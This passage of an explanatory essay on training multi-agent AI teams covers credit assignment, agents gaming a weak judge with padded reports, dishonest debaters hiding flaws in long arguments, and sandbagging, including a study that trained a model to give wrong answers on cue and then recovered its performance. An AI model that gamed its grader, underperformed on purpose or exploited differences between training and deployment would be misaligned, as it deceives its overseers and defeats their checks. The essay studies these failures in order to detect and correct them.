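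Each team trained for 240 steps on 200 problems, and Park repeated each condition with five random seeds. The table gives results on 50 new problems, with a single agent for comparison. The gap is the judge's average score minus the share of problems solved, and the ± figures are standard errors across seeds:

| Condition | Problems solved | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
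| Shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

With counterfactual credit, the judge's score nearly matched the share of problems solved. The gap between them was smaller than with the shared reward. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from a lower score (0.63 instead of 0.75) and the rest from more solved problems. The reduction in the gap is fairly clear despite the small number of seeds, but the increase in solved problems is not, because it is only about one and a half times its standard error.

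Nearly all the judge's mistakes were scoring failing code too high. Across 1,000 evaluations, failing code had an average score of 0.61 and working code 0.73. The judge gave 0.5 or more to code that failed on 40.5% of the problems, and less than 0.5 to code that worked on only 1.3%. About half the programs failed, so roughly four in five failing programs got at least 0.5.

In one case, the agents had to count how often a short string occurs in a longer one, including overlaps. They used a standard function that skips overlaps and would find "aa" twice in "aaaa" instead of three times. The judge gave this solution 0.8. In another failed attempt, the judge praised the team for discussion and peer review. A simple classifier using only the words in a conversation predicted with 67% to 74% accuracy whether the gap was in the higher or lower half, so the agents' writing style may have influenced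 the judge.

Counterfactual credit rewards each agent for its effect on the judge's score, even when its message raises that score without improving the code. This weakens Park's argument that counterfactual credit reduces gaming because it ties each agent's reward to its "real marginal effect". The theorem by Li and colleagues also implies that counterfactual credit leaves the average update unchanged, because the amount it subtracts doesn't depend on what the agent did. On that reasoning, it should reinforce gaming as much as a shared reward does.

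An unusual detail of the training may explain this. Park writes that each agent's credit multiplies the team's advantage, whereas counterfactual credit normally replaces the reward from which training computes the advantage. Suppose an attempt scores below average, with an advantage of −1, and one agent made it worse, with a credit of −0.2. The product is +0.2, so training would reinforce that agent's harmful contribution. If the code follows this description, the condition isn't ordinary counterfactual credit. The credits are also differences between scores, so they are mostly smaller than the scores themselves. The teams may therefore have gamed the judge less because their training updates were smaller.

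However, training did raise the share of training problems solved, by 0.13 with counterfactual credit and by 0.15 with the shared reward. Results on new problems are available only for steps 120 and 240, so they don't show whether counterfactual credit improved the team or just kept it from getting worse. Park also writes that the effect grew with training, but the gap fell by about the same amount with counterfactual credit (from 0.10 to 0.03) as with individual grades (from 0.31 to 0.25).

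The project hasn't been peer reviewed, and it used one pair of models, one kind of task and 50 test problems. It varied only credit assignment, and no condition took a minimum or maximum over component scores. It does show that giving each agent its own score from the same weak judge didn't reduce gaming. A designer who wants component scores for a minimum rule also needs better checkers.

### Finding the faulty part

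Better checking takes fewer resources if it is aimed at the right place. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose that when a team succeeds, its agents divide the reward by Shapley value. When it fails, a judge looks for the first error, and training penalises that message and rewards later attempts to repair the damage. Earlier methods for single models mark everything after the first error as wrong, which would punish a teammate that tried to fix it. Yang and colleagues present only theory, and their method depends on a judge that can find the error, whereas a padded security report succeeds because the judge can't find it.

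In debate, an opponent looks for the errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the form most relevant here, one side supports its claim with a series of steps and the other chooses which step to attack. If that step is complicated, its defender breaks it into smaller steps, and the opponent chooses again until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

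A claim that needs every step to be true is only as good as its weakest step, so the opponent is in effect looking for that step. This saves the judge a lot of work. Suppose the security reviewer claims that all 100 pages of the website are safe, and one isn't. A judge who checks one page at random has a 1% chance of picking the unsafe one, but an opponent who has found it can tell the judge which page to check. If the argument has three levels, and each claim splits into ten steps at the next level, the opponent needs just three choices to get from the main claim to one of 1,000 details.

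Debate can also catch padding without a high rate of random re-checks. In the earlier example, an expert needed to catch at least 43% of padded reports to deter the reviewer under the minimum rule. An opponent that found a real hole in that share of padded reports would also deter the reviewer, and the judge would only have to confirm the hole. The opponent can't win by inventing holes as long as the judge can tell they aren't real. But it has to find what the reviewer missed, and an opponent built from the same model may miss the same things, like the reviewers with correlated errors.

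A more fundamental objection is that a faulty argument may have no flaw that anyone can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, and so that some step is wrong, but neither debater may be able to find that step. If the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere" as a winning reply, the same reply also defeats every correct long argument.

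The minimum can also fail as a way of judging arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be true. The weakest step is still 99% likely, so judging by the minimum would lead us to accept the conclusion. But if the steps are independent, the small doubts about each one compound, and the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a reply. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability and doesn't have to find the faulty one. The prover must then pick a step whose estimate it disputes and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example, the estimator can assign 99% to every step, which gives the conclusion a probability of 37%. The prover, rather than the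 critic, now has to locate the mistake, and a dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is too low.

An honest prover could have trouble with the same argument. If all 100 steps are true, each estimate is only one percentage point too low, and correcting one of them hardly changes the conclusion. The paper therefore assumes that true claims have *stable* arguments, meaning their conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. For example, an argument with three independent lines of support, any of which would be enough, is stable. If each line is 90% likely to hold, the probability that at least one holds is 99.9%, and lowering each estimate by a point barely changes that. Given this assumption, the paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

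In the terms used for teams, such an argument is a search, while the argument with 100 steps is a chain. It is unclear how many of the claims designers need to check have stable arguments. The security reviewer's claim is probably one of the harder cases, because a website is safe only if every page is safe.

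## Sandbagging by a component

The security reviewer may score 0.4 because it can't find more holes, because it is free-riding to save effort, or because it is sandbagging for some other reason, such as an instruction to do badly or an unwelcome consequence of doing well. The checker receives the same thin report in each case.

Changing the reviewer's circumstances can help separate these explanations. If its score rises when the designer removes a penalty on tokens, it was probably saving effort. If the score jumps after training on a handful of expert reviews, it probably already had the ability. If neither change raises the score, inability becomes more likely but not certain. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training on demonstrations can fail for mundane reasons. For example, a model may do a task better by its own methods than by imitating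 people.

It is unclear how often models sandbag without prompting. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI, describes two well-known demonstrations. One prompt told the model to answer certain questions wrongly, and the other said that the model would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 32 unprompted cases of models giving up on tasks with ample resources left, but giving up isn't necessarily deliberate underperformance. Park found no clear sandbagging in the teams trained under a weak judge.

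Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team of researchers prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified one model correctly at first, and two after being allowed to fine-tune the models.

### What holding back costs

Suppose the reviewer could write a report worth 0.9, the programmer and the test writer score 0.8 and 0.7 as before, and the checker is accurate. The team's reward then depends on how much of its ability the reviewer uses:

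| Reviewer's score | Minimum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.767 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.733 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.633 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A reviewer that delivers 0.4 instead of 0.9 lowers the minimum by 0.3 and the maximum by only 0.1. Under the minimum rule, the reward stays the same as the reviewer's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, because the test writer's 0.7 sets it. Below 0.7, the reward falls as fast as the reviewer's score. Under the maximum rule, the reward falls with the reviewer's score only until it reaches the programmer's 0.8, and stays there even if the reviewer's score falls to 0. Components below the best can hold back without lowering the maximum at all. If the reviewer delivers 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 even when the programmer and the test writer both deliver nothing.

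Training pushes against sandbagging only when the sandbagging lowers the team's reward. Under the minimum rule, if a reviewer's scores vary around 0.4, training pushes them up only as far as the test writer's 0.7, which leaves 0.2 of the reviewer's ability unused. Under the maximum rule, training doesn't push this reviewer's scores up at all.

### Teammates trained on someone else's failure

A drawback of the minimum rule's heavier penalty is that one component can lower the reward for everyone. If the reviewer performs at exactly 0.4 in every attempt and the others always do better, the team's reward never varies, so the programmer and the test writer stop learning too.

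Suppose instead that the reviewer holds back in two of four attempts, and the team earns 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Every component then gets advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, whatever the quality of its own work. If the reviewer's holding back is unrelated to the code, this noise cancels out over many attempts, like other noise from a shared reward. But if the reviewer holds back mostly on long programs, for example, the programmer learns to write short ones, and nothing in the team's reward shows that the reviewer was the cause.

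The maximum rule doesn't fully protect the teammates either. In the same four attempts the maximum would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and dividing by the standard deviation again gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The smaller gap would affect the advantages less if the rewards also varied for other reasons. Under this rule, only a component that never has the best score can hold back without disturbing anyone's training. Training each component on its own score would avoid the problem under both rules, but it would remove the incentive to help teammates, which mattered a great deal in the pooling task of Jha and colleagues.

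### What a team's result shows about its members

Often the designer can't see a trustworthy score for each component and knows only whether the whole system passed. If every component must succeed, a pass shows that they all did, but a failure doesn't show which ones failed. If one success is enough, a failure shows that they all failed, but a pass doesn't show which ones succeeded.

Suppose three components each succeed 80% of the time, independently. When all must succeed, the team passes 51% of the time. After a failure, the chance that a particular component failed is 41%, compared with 20% beforehand. In a team of ten such components, it is only 22%, because at least one component fails in almost every attempt. When one success is enough, a team failure shows that every component failed, but with three components this happens in only 0.8% of attempts. A pass provides very little information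 about a particular component, raising the chance that it succeeded from 80% to 80.6%.

Regrouping the members can provide the missing information. *Exploration vs. Exploitation in Team Formation for Collaborative Work* (Johari, Kamble and colleagues, 2018) studies a labour platform that pairs freelancers and has data only on whether each pair succeeds. Each worker is permanently either good or bad. In the weakest-link version, a pair succeeds only if both workers are good, and in the strongest-link version one good worker is enough.

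Suppose that under the weakest-link rule A and B fail together while C and D succeed. C and D must both be good, so the platform can learn whether each of the other two workers is good by pairing A with C and B with D. But if A and B are both bad, both new pairs fail, whereas C and D would have succeeded together.

Finding bad workers takes longer without using proven ones as testers. Johari and colleagues propose a method that keeps proven pairs together and merges the remaining workers into larger and larger groups. The members of each group have all failed with one another, so at most one of them is good. When good workers from two groups succeed together, their success shows that everyone else in both groups is bad.

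With this method, a bad worker is paired with 1.5 good ones on average before the platform identifies it, which loses 0.75 successes. Among 1,000 workers of whom 200 are bad, about 150 successes are lost. In a large population, no other method that keeps proven workers together does better. Using the proven workers to test everyone else in the second round is faster, but loses about a third more successes when nearly all workers are good. When fewer than a third are good, splitting some proven pairs and using their members as testers reduces the loss.

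Under the strongest-link rule, known bad workers make the best testers, because a pair that contains one succeeds only if the other worker is good. Suppose A and B have succeeded together, and E and F have failed together, so E and F are both bad. The platform then pairs A with E and B with F. This test never lowers the number of successes in that round. If A and B are both good, the new pairs produce two successes instead of one, and if only one of them is good, they still produce one.

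In *Online Team Formation under Different Synergies* (Eichhorn, Banerjee and Kempe, 2022), an adversary rather than chance decides which workers are good. It sees each round's pairs before deciding, but its choices must fit all earlier results and keep the number of good workers fixed. With 100 workers, 80 of them good, it can make any method lose at least 20 successes under the weakest-link rule, and the paper's own method loses at most 25. Under the strongest-link rule, the figures are about 15 and 16. So in the worst case, finding the weak members means losing more successes when everyone must succeed.

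Designers of AI teams can run such tests on practice problems, where a failed pairing wastes only computation. They can also replace one component and keep the rest, as Xu and colleagues did in their software team. The replacement needs to be a different model, because a copy probably has the same weaknesses.

### Members that choose when to underperform

Both team-formation studies assume that ability is fixed and always shows in the result. Even the adversary can't contradict an earlier result, so a worker who has once succeeded in a weakest-link pair counts as good from then on. If a component can choose when to underperform, a success still proves that it has the ability, leaving luck and gaming aside, but doesn't show that it will use that ability next time.

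Sandbagging also makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose C has already been shown to be good and then fails when paired with A. If abilities are fixed, A must be bad. But if C can hold back, A may be good, and any later conclusion that relies on A being bad may be wrong. Under the strongest-link rule, a failed pair still shows that neither member performed well in that attempt, but it no longer shows that neither could have.

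Repeating the tests helps if a component holds back at random. If it holds back in 30% of attempts, the chance that it never does so is 17% over five tests and 3% over ten. Eichhorn and colleagues suggest replaying teams and averaging their scores when the feedback is noisy, but they leave open how many extra failures this would cause. Averaging works only if the tests are a fair sample of the component's ordinary work. If the component holds back only in circumstances that the tests don't include, more tests won't reveal it.

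### Training a model out of sandbagging

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good work only if some attempts contain it. Suppose a component passes its check 80% of the time when it tries. If it tries in 10% of attempts, about half of all groups of eight attempts contain at least one pass. If it tries in one attempt in a thousand, only about one group in 157 does. If it never tries, every attempt fails, so training has nothing to reinforce and the updates look the same as those for a component that can't do the task.

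A shared reward weakens the signal further. If one teammate passes 80% of the time and the other 70%, a rare good review changes the team's result in 56% of cases when all three must succeed, but in only 6% when one success is enough.

Ryd and colleagues, from MATS, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether training can recover a model's hidden ability when the supervisor is weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, a red team trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, to give plausible but wrong answers when its prompt told it to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A blue team then tried to restore the model's performance using GPT-4o-mini as a weak supervisor, Llama 3.1-8B as a very weak one, and ten verified answers. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming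 problems. The red team knew the blue team's full training set-up in advance, which makes the results more conservative.

The table shows how much of the model's normal performance each kind of training recovered:

| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
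| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | Almost none in nearly all runs |
| Imitation of a supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Ten answers can't have taught the model olympiad mathematics, so they must mainly have changed whether it used what it already knew. Imitating a poor supervisor helps for the same reason. The supervisor's answers are often wrong, but imitating them breaks the model's habit of answering wrongly on purpose. The model then makes some real attempts, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the good ones.

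Without that initial step, reinforcement learning failed even when the checking was reliable. With the ten verified answers, the model tried too few correct solutions to learn from. When a weak supervisor did the checking, the model gamed the reward, and its answers became more convincing but no more accurate.

The good results also depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could, and the supervisor was very weak, the recovered share fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some of these runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly undid the improvement. The Decoder concludes that prompts, system settings and context should look the same to the model in training and deployment.

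Recovery may be harder outside this experiment. The red team instilled the sandbagging through narrow training, so it may have been shallower than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. The tasks were also short, and an agent that works through many steps has more places to underperform. Although the study didn't involve teams, it suggests training a suspected sandbagger on demonstrations of its own job before relying on a team reward. The security reviewer, for instance, would first be trained on a few expert reviews.

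### Work that can be checked and work that can't

Three years before these results, *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023) proposed a general limit on sandbagging. According to the hypothesis, if a model that isn't vastly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can get the model to do it, with rare exceptions. People don't need to be able to do the task themselves. In Carlsmith's example, nobody knows how to hack a certain computer, but only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on its screen. If the hypothesis is true, training could probably get a capable model to produce the banana, even if the model strongly preferred not to.

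The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, and training with a reliable check can bring it out. The main argument against it is that if every attempt at the hack fails, and nobody can demonstrate a successful one, it isn't clear what training should reward. Carlsmith therefore also offered a weaker version, limited to tasks that people can already do and demonstrate. He was unsure whether the stronger version was true.

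Ryd and colleagues' results support the weaker version more directly, because ten correct demonstrations were enough, while ten correct answers used only for checking were not. They also give the stronger version some support. A model as small as Llama 3.1-8B presumably can't solve most olympiad problems, yet imitating its attempts was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The stronger version allows any existing method, including this combination. The blue-banana case would be harder if no supervisor could produce even a poor attempt that resembled the real thing.

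Part of the disagreement is about what "capable" means. In a reply to Carlsmith's post, one commenter objects that researchers often call a model capable of a task if brief fine-tuning gets it to do the task, which would make the hypothesis true by definition. Another proposes counting a model as capable if it would do the task after training on up to 1,000 demonstrations, including hypothetical ones that nobody can write. Under that definition the hypothesis could be false, but it would be hard to test on tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

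The hypothesis gives no reassurance about a component whose work people can't check. Carlsmith's example is a model that could produce excellent ideas for AI safety research but isn't motivated to. If people can't tell which ideas will work, they can only train it to produce ideas that look good to them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes much of this research as consisting of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

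For such a component, the minimum rule's penalty for sandbagging can disappear. A reviewer that delivers 0.4 instead of 0.9 does not lower the team's reward if padding makes the report look worth at least 0.7. Sandbagging and gaming then occur together, and neither can be detected from the reward.

Designers can make some of this work checkable. Carlsmith argues that models which do checkable tasks well can help people check harder ones. In the website team, a programmer whose code the checker can test might build a tool that plants holes and counts how many the reviewer finds. The planted holes would have to look like real ones, because Ryd and colleagues' results depended on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. Even then, the count covers only the kinds of hole someone thought to plant, so a reviewer that finds all of them may still leave out other kinds.
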